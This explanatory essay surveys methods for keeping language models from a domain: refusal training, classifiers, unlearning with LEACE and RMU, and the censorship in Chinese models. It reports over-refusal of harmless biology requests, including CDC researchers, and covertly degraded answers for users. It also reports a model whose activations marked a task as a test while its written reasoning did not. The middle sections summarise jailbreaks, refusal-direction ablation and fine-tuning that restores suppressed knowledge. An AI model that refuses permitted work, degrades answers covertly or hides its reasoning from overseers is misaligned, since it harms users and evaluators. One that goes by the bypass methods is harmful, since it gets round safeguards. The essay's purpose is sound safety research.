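# Can capable AI models be kept from reasoning about whole domains?

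## What it means to keep a model from a domain

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, one word or word fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large collection of documents. Because those documents cover many subjects, the same model can usually draft letters, discuss virology, repair software and play passable chess. Developers sometimes want to remove one domain, meaning a body of facts and skills such as virology or the Rust programming language, and leave the rest unchanged. One motive is to prevent misuse. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) observes that the same ability can help one person cure a disease and another make one. The other motive is to keep an AI system built for one task from reasoning about matters outside it.

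Keeping a model from a domain can mean several things, and a method that achieves one of them may do nothing to achieve the others.

### Training vocabulary

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns text into a prediction. They start out random. During pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a set of documents, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The loss measures the model's prediction error, so a low loss on medical articles means that the model predicts them well. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 article from the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, are small by commercial standards, with 6.9 billion weights, and were trained on 550 billion tokens.

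Post-training comes next and uses far less text. It teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that pretraining gives a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately and that post-training only draws them out in a usable form. On this view, a developer who waits until post-training to act starts with a model that has already learned the domain. Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model, by its developer or by someone else who has the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it.

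A model's weights stay fixed once training ends. Its representations are temporary patterns of numbers, called activations, that form in its layers as it processes a particular text and stand for concepts in that text. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is text that a model writes on the way to an answer. The model reads each step it has written before writing the next, so it can reach a conclusion in twenty steps that it would miss in one.

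### Four goals

Chess positions in which a king is in check are a harmless example of a domain. A king is in check when an enemy piece attacks it, and the player must end the attack at once by moving the king, capturing the attacker or putting a piece in between. Suppose a developer wants a chess-playing model to have nothing to do with such positions.

The least a developer can aim for is a model that says nothing about the domain. If the domain is checks in chess, the model declines to suggest a move when the king is in check but is otherwise unchanged. It still recognizes the attack and has the right move available, so a user who words the request in a way the developer did not foresee may well get it.

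A more demanding goal is that the model does not represent check, so that nothing inside it marks the king as under attack while it processes the position. Researchers look for such marks with a probe. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of a program that plays the board game Hex, describes the method. Researchers label many positions by whether a concept is present, record the network's activations on each, and train a simple linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. They then compare its accuracy on new positions with its accuracy on a control task. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed DeepMind's self-taught chess program for many human concepts, including check, which became steadily easier to detect over the first layers of the network. But they point out that a probe may have found something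 that only correlates with the concept, and that a linear probe misses information the network encodes nonlinearly.

A model can pass the probe test and still retain the ability to answer a check. Suppose the developer adjusts it so that its activations turn to noise whenever a check appears on the board. The probe then detects nothing and the model plays nonsensical moves, but the replies it once learned may remain in the weights, where a little fine-tuning can restore them. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on how loosely the field uses the word "unlearning", calls this kind of intervention obfuscation and distinguishes it from deletion.

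To say that a model does not know a domain is to make a claim about its weights. The clearest case is a model whose training data left the domain out from the start. Even such a model may still represent the domain internally. Rathi and Radford kept medical text out of pretraining, then fitted probes to the resulting models. The probes could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on an ordinary model could. Rathi and Radford explain this by saying that the filtered models separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. In line with this, probes on the same models did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model can thus recognise a subject it knows next to nothing about, which helps a developer who also wants it to refuse questions on that subject.

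The hardest goal is to make the model unable to work out the domain for itself. Suppose a chess model has never seen a reply to check but knows how every piece moves and that it must not lose its king. It can go through its possible moves and discard each one that would let the opponent capture the king. The remaining moves are all the legal replies. A model can have much of this ability even without reasoning step by step. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) found that a chess model with no training on replies to check put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check, yet ranked the legal replies almost as well as a model that had the training. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove the knowledge the model reasons from. Here that knowledge is how the pieces move, and without it the model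 could not play chess at all.

### Facts, skills and willingness

A domain also includes facts, skills and the model's willingness to use them. In chess, one fact is that no piece can block a knight's check, and one skill is finding a legal reply in a position that has never occurred before. Willingness determines whether the model gives that reply to a user who asks for it. Refusal training changes only willingness, and EleutherAI note that users of an open-weight model can simply fine-tune the refusals away.

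Facts look like the easiest part of a domain to remove because one can list them, but it is hard to decide where the list should end. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. Facts can also come back through a search tool or a document that the user pastes into the prompt, and a model that has the surrounding skills can then use them.

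Skills are harder to delimit, because training on one kind of example improves performance on others. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who has trained a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and must now undo the effect. A model that had stopped reproducing the solutions would pass a test that checks only whether it still answers those problems, even if it kept the general mathematical ability it gained from them. The researchers call such an ability a derived capability. In a dangerous domain, a model may know many isolated facts but lack the skill to combine them into a plan, or it may have forgotten the facts but kept its general skill at planning and troubleshooting.

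### How researchers score success

Experiments report at least two results, because a method could make a model safe by making it useless. Forget performance is how well the model does on the forget set, the material it should lose or never learn. Retain performance is how well it does on the retain set, the material on which it should stay as good as before. The most informative part of the retain set is the material closest to the forbidden domain, since damage is likely to show there first. Rathi and Radford used medicine as their forget set. They measured loss on PubMed articles for medicine itself, on biology preprints for the nearest field, and on papers from physics, philosophy and other fields for everything else.

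Many studies also use multiple-choice questions. With four options, blind guessing earns 25% on average, so the baseline is 25% rather than zero. A score of 65% is 40 points above chance, while a score of 29% is only four points above it. A model that scores far below 25% must have some way of recognising the right answers to avoid them so consistently, so its low score isn't evidence that it knows less than a model that guesses.

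For open-ended questions, it is less obvious how low a treated model should score. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for cases where the treated model is indistinguishable, exactly or within a stated tolerance, from a model trained from scratch on *D* without *F*, where *D* is the training data and *F* is the forget set. The retrained model would still give some partly correct answers from general knowledge. A treated model that fails every question therefore scores too low, and may only have learned to withhold answers. Few developers can afford the second training run, and many published scores don't include this comparison.

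None of these figures measures how thoroughly the domain has been removed, so researchers test that by trying to restore it with fine-tuning. Some measure the recovery cost, which is how much fine-tuning a model needs to reach a set level of performance. Rathi and Radford, for example, count the fine-tuning needed before a filtered model predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Others fix the amount of fine-tuning and measure how well the model then performs. Roland and colleagues fine-tune every model on the same small sample of the forbidden domain, about half a million tokens in their main experiments, and then score it again. If performance jumps back after so little text, the domain was suppressed and not removed. Recovery costs from different papers are seldom directly comparable, because one paper gives them as a share of all pretraining tokens and another, like Marosi and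 Antal, as a share of what a model of the same size would need to learn the skill from scratch.

The compute slowdown measures how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict text from the filtered domain, called the forget domain, as well as a filtered model does. Researchers first train unfiltered models with increasing amounts of computation and plot how their loss on the forget domain falls. They then measure a filtered model's loss on that domain and use the plot to find how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is *C* / *C\**, where *C* is the computation used to train the filtered model and *C\** is the smaller amount the unfiltered model would need. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of about 30 when they filtered out whole medical documents and more than 7,000 when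 they filtered out individual medical tokens.

Roland and colleagues' compute ratio is the inverse of the slowdown. It is the fraction of the ordinary model's training compute that would produce the observed loss, so it ranges from 0 for perfect removal to 1 for an untouched capability. A small model trained on children's stories, with every story about a deadline or time limit left out, still had a ratio of 0.65 on such stories, a slowdown of only about 1.5 times. Stories about deadlines presumably share most of their language with other stories, whereas medicine has its own vocabulary.

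The large slowdown figures compare the filtered model with a lightly trained model that matches it only in loss on medical text. The lightly trained model is bad at everything, while the filtered model is bad at medicine but competent elsewhere. The slowdown also doesn't measure how much training it takes to undo the filtering. According to Marosi and Antal, fine-tuning on less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens was enough to undo it in Rathi and Radford's experiments, so a slowdown of 7,000 does not mean an attacker must repeat thousands of training runs.

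### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the research on dangerous domains relies on one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a set of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The conference version has 3,668 questions, which *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. (Another version counts 4,157.) Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

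Li and colleagues used proxy questions because a public list of truly dangerous questions and answers would itself help an attacker. They asked about knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous kind, and removed whatever their experts flagged as sensitive. To check the proxy, they privately tested two models, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions they had removed. The scores were close to those on the public set, which is reasonable evidence that the proxy works for biology, but it remains untested for the other two subjects.

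To check what a model retains, researchers usually pair WMDP with MMLU, a general exam of roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. The pairing helps identify methods that damage general knowledge along with the target. One older unlearning technique that Li and colleagues tried lowered a model's score on the biology questions only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 45.2% and its ability to hold a conversation collapsed. However, an average over 57 subjects can hide damage in subjects close to the target. Li and colleagues' own method kept the overall MMLU score at 57.0%, but the model did much worse on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which cover ordinary textbook material.

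A multiple-choice proxy can overstate what a model knows. Models score above chance on some questions when they see only the four answers, presumably because the wording of the options gives the right one away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which EleutherAI's article summarises, therefore removed the questions open to such shortcuts, about a third of the biology set, leaving 868.

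A multiple-choice score can also mislead about how dangerous a model is. Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Picking one answer out of four is also much easier than writing a correct one. In addition to multiple-choice tests, Rathi and Radford had their models answer consumers' health questions in free text and used another model to grade the answers for relevance, coherence and correctness.

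The more serious gap is that the test leaves out reasoning. Li and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as its answer. This measures what a model can recall at once, without consulting documents or reasoning in writing. A model could score 25% on such a test and still work out many of the answers if it had an hour to reason.

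## Training a model to refuse, and blocking what it says

Most attempts to keep a model from reasoning about a domain start by restricting its answers. A developer can train the model to refuse, or add a second system that blocks certain requests and replies. Both methods are quick to apply and revise because the developer doesn't need to find where in the weights knowledge of the domain is stored.

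### How refusal training works

Suppose a developer wants a coding assistant to decline everything about the Rust programming language. The developer first collects requests, such as a question about why Rust's compiler rejects a function, and has people or another model write a reply to each, perhaps a short apology and an offer to help with another language. The model trains on these pairs much as it trained on documents, which makes the words of the refusal more probable after such requests. The collection also needs ordinary answers to questions that only resemble the forbidden ones, such as how to get rust off a bicycle chain or how C++ manages memory, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse too much.

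Written examples cover only the requests that somebody thought of, so developers usually add a stage of training by reward. The usual method follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. The model writes several replies to one request, people rank them, and a separate network learns to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model so that replies with a high predicted score become more probable. In the Rust example, a polite refusal of a Rust question would score well, while a Rust tutorial or a refusal to discuss Python would score badly. The model's caution depends on how heavily the developer penalises each of these mistakes. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a model instead of people to judge harmful replies, following a short list of written principles.

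Models that reason in writing can also learn the policy itself. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI gave a model the safety policy and a request, had it reason about the relevant rules before answering, and kept the examples that another model graded highly. They then removed the policy from the prompts and trained on these examples, so the model learned to recall the rules unaided. Next, they used reinforcement learning with a grader that could see the policy. A model trained this way on a Rust policy would note that a request concerns Rust, recall that it may name the language's inventor but may not write code in it, and reply accordingly.

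None of these stages penalises knowledge of Rust, and to refuse well the model must still recognise Rust code when the user hasn't named the language.

### Classifiers and fallback models

A classifier here is a separate, usually smaller model that checks whether a conversation falls into a forbidden category. Developers can run it on the request, the reply or both, and can retrain it without changing the main model.

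Anthropic relied on classifiers when it released one new model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, at first organisations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its output. When a classifier fires, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Programmers who call the model from their own software get a refusal with a stated reason unless they have set up a fallback.

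According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the release, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers don't fire, and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they do. The classifiers therefore reduce ability in biology and cybersecurity only to the level of the previous model, which Anthropic considers safe enough to answer. By August the fallback was the newer Opus 5, so the help available in the blocked domains had presumably improved too.

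A classifier sometimes blocks harmless requests and sometimes lets harmful ones through, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company weighed these errors. Its cybersecurity classifiers block requests that are clearly harmful, requests that could serve either attack or defence, and some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin, and a request that slips past the classifier will often fall within it. The margin also causes over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

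### What refusal leaves in place

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each one, refusal depended on a single direction in the model's activations, a very small part of what the network computes. Suppressing that direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously declined, and strengthening it made them decline harmless ones. Their scores on most general tests hardly changed, so the knowledge needed to answer the harmful requests had been there throughout.

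In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with the same models before that training, token by token, on replies to harmful requests. The two versions differed mainly over the first few tokens and made similar predictions after that. A model without safety training also became much safer if its reply began with a stock phrase of refusal. Safety training had largely taught the models how to open a reply. Qi and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to train models on replies that start with harmful content and then turn into a refusal. These models were harder to mislead, so the weakness came partly from the choice of training examples.

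The chat models in those papers are old now, but the problem remains for open-weight models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, examined a leading Chinese open-weight model last summer. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) treats results from prompting alone as only a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse, since users can also remove the model's refusals. Classifiers help even less, because anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers can leave the classifier out.

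### How often the safeguards fail

A jailbreak is a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards. Published success rates range from near 0% to near 100%, partly because models differ and testers count different things.

CAISI reported in September 2025 that the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models in the comparison. GLM-5.2 did better in 2026. It refused most malicious questions about cyberattack, jailbroken or not, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. Yet it did not refuse once in ten longer tasks that had it develop working software exploits. GLM-5.2 seems to decline when a request announces a bad purpose and to comply when similar work looks like an ordinary technical job. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's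 Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a newer Chinese model, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

American models fail too. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported that researchers at the network company Cisco got information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with success rates as high as 88%. Anthropic's results for Fable 5 look far better. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to win a bounty and found no universal jailbreak (one that opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour), although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. These results are compatible because Anthropic's bounty result counts only the most serious kind of failure, and a model could pass that test while leaking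 many single answers. Cisco's figure is also a maximum, and some of the information extracted may be of little use to an attacker.

Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. When the US government learned of this in June 2026, it imposed export controls on both forms of the model, and Anthropic took them offline. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including Opus 4.8, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. It concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work. The government lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming more often. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, and aims to make serious jailbreaks slow and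 expensive to find. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the later Fable 5.1.

### Censorship in Chinese models

To study what remains in a model trained to refuse, researchers often train one to hide something and then look for it. But information hidden for an experiment may be easier to find than information a company has trained its product to withhold. Chinese models provide a more natural case. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that require providers in China to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Developers there have therefore trained capable general models to avoid a domain, and many of them publish the weights.

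A model's answers can be much more censored in one language than in another. In late 2025 CAISI put political questions to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, and measured the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese the model was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. Kimi K2 Thinking thus gives different accounts of the same events depending on the language, which suggests that its weights contain the fuller account. This doesn't prove that the model could give that account in Chinese, because models learn from different documents in each language, and much of the Chinese-language web had been censored before any model trained on it.

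Liu and colleagues ran a tighter comparison, using requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity that differed only in the cities and the name of the government. Four Chinese-developed models refused 86% of the English requests when the setting was China, 24% when it was a foreign country and 28.5% when the places were invented. Asked to help organise a petition, Kimi offered a practical plan for a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels for Chinese cities, although the task required the same skill in both cases. American models showed a smaller gap, refusing 23% of the requests about China and none about the foreign country.

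The Chinese models also refused more often when a request would help people to organise, even in support of the government. Liu and colleagues connect this with earlier research on Chinese censorship of social media, which found that censors tolerate a good deal of criticism and concentrate on collective action. The models were less discriminating than the censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Liu and colleagues then gave the models the same material in Chinese and asked them to classify it instead of acting on it. Three of the four never refused this task and correctly labelled the criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time, so they could draw the distinction even though their refusals did not follow it. The fourth, Doubao, declined to classify some of the requests about organising in China.

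When asked in Chinese, the models tended to change the subject or give a heavily qualified answer to requests they would have refused outright in English. These deflections made up 23% of answers to the political requests in Chinese and 2% in English, and a tester who counts only refusals will miss them. Liu and colleagues found a smaller gap between requests about China and requests about other countries when they asked in Chinese, which appears to conflict with CAISI's findings. The deflections probably explain part of this difference, but counting them did not close it entirely, and the two groups tested different models and measured different things. In a separate, preliminary test, an automated search for other wordings got past 74.5% of the Chinese models' English refusals. Across all the models, those that refused more often were not more resistant to rewording.

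None of this measures how much knowledge remains. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, using two open-weight Qwen3 models from Alibaba. They assembled 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of the Uyghurs, and more than 1,500 checked facts that a good answer might contain. They sampled ten answers to each question. The smaller model, with 8 billion weights, mentioned 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to China, it mentioned 73%. The fine-tuning data contained none of the facts, so the model must have had them already.

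That is the strongest evidence in this area that training a model to withhold facts leaves its knowledge intact, but the experiment favoured that result. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so the models probably knew the facts. No method they tried removed every false answer, and the models may have still withheld the facts they never stated, or never learned them. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples also made the answers more truthful, whereas fine-tuning on the same chat questions with replies written by DeepSeek made them less so. Some of the censorship may therefore wear off when a model is trained on something else.

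Whether models built on Chinese ones inherit their censorship is still in dispute. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that the San Francisco laboratory CTGT had trained a new model on the output of a censored DeepSeek model. CTGT compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts and found that the new model had not taken on the censorship. But MPF's *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the political guidance in them. The findings may differ because the models were built differently. A developer who starts from a Chinese model's weights inherits any changes that censorship training made to them, while one who trains another model on selected output copies only what that output contains. Casademunt and colleagues noticed something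 similar when they left a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 out of their study because it produced far fewer falsehoods than the original. However, CTGT tested only one pair of models, which is too little to settle the matter.

### The cost of blocking most of biology

Anthropic deliberately released Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the reasons. The company's tests showed that the model could give someone building a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. Harmful and useful work in biology are also hard to tell apart. People who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the release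 by weeks or months, and it preferred to release the model with the broad block in place.

In the system card, Anthropic treated the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

Users soon found that the safeguards blocked too much. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the blocking had become a running joke and that users reported harmless requests stopping their sessions mid-task. One user complained that the model still would not explain how babies are made. Constantin's report on the Cisco tests mentions a more serious case, in which Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus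 outbreak. A classifier that reads only the text cannot easily distinguish such researchers from impostors.

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a new classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts on the changes, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the system. People can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions, and health professionals get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic is setting up access for vetted researchers who do that work.

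If the new classifier still catches the dangerous requests, as Anthropic reports it generally does, then most of what the old one blocked was harmless. The 85% doesn't measure how much protection the company gave up. To work that out, we would need to know how often each classifier misses a harmful request, and the announcement doesn't include those figures.

### The covert limits on AI development

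Fable 5 also came with a restriction that users were not supposed to notice. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original passage from the system card. The restriction applied to requests about building frontier language models, such as those about pretraining pipelines or AI chip design. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers worse by altering the prompt, pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction or making small changes to its weights. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

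Anthropic acted because it worried about speeding up other AI developers whose systems would carry similar risks but might not have similar safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but it argued that a technical barrier would keep Claude from helping the people most willing to break those terms.

The reaction was hostile, even from some people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the case that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's,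 which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, predicted that the limits would affect people developing AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic maintained that its restriction was narrow and would not affect the vast majority of AI research.

Anthropic apologised and changed the policy within about a day. Flagged requests now go visibly to Opus, as they do in biology and cybersecurity. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for making the safeguard invisible at first. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so making one robust enough takes time. An invisible one can be aimed more narrowly, which meant a quicker release and few false alarms. Willison welcomed the change but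 wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

The critics had the stronger argument, at least on secrecy. A user who is secretly given a poor answer may rely on it instead of going elsewhere, as they could after a refusal. Covert limits would also have made outside tests misleading. An evaluator measuring Fable 5's skill at AI development would have found it weak, even though Anthropic's own staff were using the same weights at full strength.

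### Reasoning about the domain, or only reporting it

Whether a blocked model has stopped reasoning about a domain depends on where the block is. If a classifier diverts the request before the main model begins, only the fallback model reasons about it. If the classifier acts on the output, the main model has already done at least some of the reasoning. A model trained to refuse reads every request itself, and one that has learned a written policy must also reason about the request, at least far enough to decide which rule applies.

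Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored Qwen models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate. The models judged this nearly as well as an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated material could also tell the censored models' false answers from their truthful ones, and for the smaller model they did so about as well as asking the model itself. The models seem to have represented the falsehoods as false, unless the probes were picking up an official tone instead. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5's activations sometimes indicated that it was treating a task as a test when its written reasoning didn't mention this. If a model's text doesn't mention a subject, that is therefore only weak evidence that the subject played no part in producing the text.

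Still, when a model recognises a request as forbidden, refusal probably prevents most of the reasoning that would matter. A hard problem may take a model thousands of words of written reasoning, and a model that declines in its first sentence never writes them.

Refusal training and output classifiers do much less when the domain comes up inside another task. Rust, for example, has strict rules about which part of a program owns a piece of memory, and those rules also help find errors in C++. A model that declines every question about Rust can still apply them when asked to check a C++ program, and neither its training nor a classifier that looks for Rust code would stop it. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to stop people from getting Rust programs, but keeping Rust out of the model's reasoning requires changing what happens inside the network, for instance with training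 that scrambles the model's representations whenever the domain comes up.

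## Removing a domain from the model's internal representations

A language model's activation for a single token is often a list of thousands of numbers. Just as two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, this list gives a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers can move these points while the model runs, or fine-tune the model so that it produces different ones when the text concerns a forbidden domain. Either change can take effect in the middle of another task, where a refusal or a filter on requests would not.

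### Erasing one concept with LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, the most precise of these methods. It applies to a concept that people can label as present or absent. The method edits the model's activations so that every number in them has zero covariance with the label, or equivalently, so that each number has the same average whether the concept is present or absent.

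Suppose a layer of a chess model produced only two numbers for each position, and four positions gave these values:

| King in check? | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Yes | (3, −2) | (2, −2) |
| No | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| No | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |

Before erasure, the positions with a check average (3, 0) and the others average (1, 0), so a probe can detect a check from the first number. LEACE replaces the first number with its overall mean, 2, and leaves the second unchanged, so both groups then average (2, 0).

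The numbers in a real network's activations are correlated, so changing one alone would do needless damage. LEACE rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the part that correlates with the label, and reverses the rescaling. The formula is *r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*), where *μ* is the average activation, *W* rescales, *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling, and *P* picks out the part to remove. This edit moves the activations least, measured by mean squared distance, of all edits that multiply them by a matrix, add a constant, and bring their covariance with the label to zero.

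Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can then achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess under any convex loss, which includes the usual losses for training probes. A linear classifier's average output for a group depends only on the group's average activation, and under a convex loss, varying the output around that average never helps. If both groups have the same average activation, using the activation therefore can't lower the loss. The guarantee doesn't extend to every measure of success, such as accuracy. In the table, a rule that labels a position a check when its second number is above 1.5 still gets three out of four right. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, and new data may differ.

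Nonlinear traces can survive as well. Squaring the second number in the table gives 4 for both positions with a check and 1 for both without, which separates them perfectly. The later layers of a network are nonlinear, so they could do something similar and make the concept readable to a linear probe again. Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have already changed, because erasers fitted separately to the untouched model may fail when they all run together. But each layer still applies nonlinear operations between one eraser and the next. Belrose and colleagues suspect that removing every nonlinear trace would wreck the representation, unless one knew in detail how the data were generated.

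Erasing a concept does more damage when more of the model's other predictions depend on it. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the representations that BERT, an older language model from Google, formed of short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict the person's gender no better than by guessing, while a classifier's accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights did far more damage, because nearly every prediction about English depends on grammar. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing random directions left it at 0.69. A domain such as virology presumably falls between gender and grammar in this respect, but it is a much larger target than either because it consists of many facts and skills rather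 than a single label.

### Scrambling the activations with RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published together with the WMDP benchmark, needs no labelled concept. It needs a sample of text from the domain and a sample of other text. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tunes a second copy on a loss with two parts:

- Forget loss: the average of ‖*h*′ − *cu*‖² over the tokens of the forget text.
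- Retain loss: the average of ‖*h*′ − *h*‖² over the tokens of the retain text.

Here *h*′ is the activation in the model being trained, *h* is the frozen model's activation for the same token, and the double bars denote the length of the difference. The vector *u* is a random direction, chosen once and kept fixed, and *c* sets how far along *u* the activations should go. Training minimises the forget loss plus *α* times the retain loss, so a larger *α* protects the rest of the model more strongly. Li and colleagues computed the loss at one fairly early layer and changed the weights only in that layer and the two before it.

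On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, RMU lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on its cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%, close to chance, while lowering the MMLU score by about one point. These figures differ slightly between versions of the paper. RMU did much better than the alternatives in 2024, although it also harmed performance on ordinary virology and computer security. In the larger Yi-34B, the virology score fell from 57.2% to 22.3% and the computer security score from 84% to 46%, while the college biology score fell by only about five points.

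Li and colleagues also tried RMU on three harmless subjects and tested a related subject that the model was supposed to keep:

| Subject removed | Score on that subject | Related subject to keep | Score on related subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 37.0% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 41.2% |
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 29.2% |

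Removing economics did fairly little damage to related subjects. Removing law took away about three quarters of the model's above-chance performance in jurisprudence. Mathematics, where the model was only slightly above chance to begin with, lost more than half of that margin. Part of the reason may be the choice of retain text. Li and colleagues had assembled retain sets of harmless biology and computing, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because training on text close to the forget set restored knowledge the model was meant to lose. The retain loss therefore gave little protection to the subjects closest to the removed domain.

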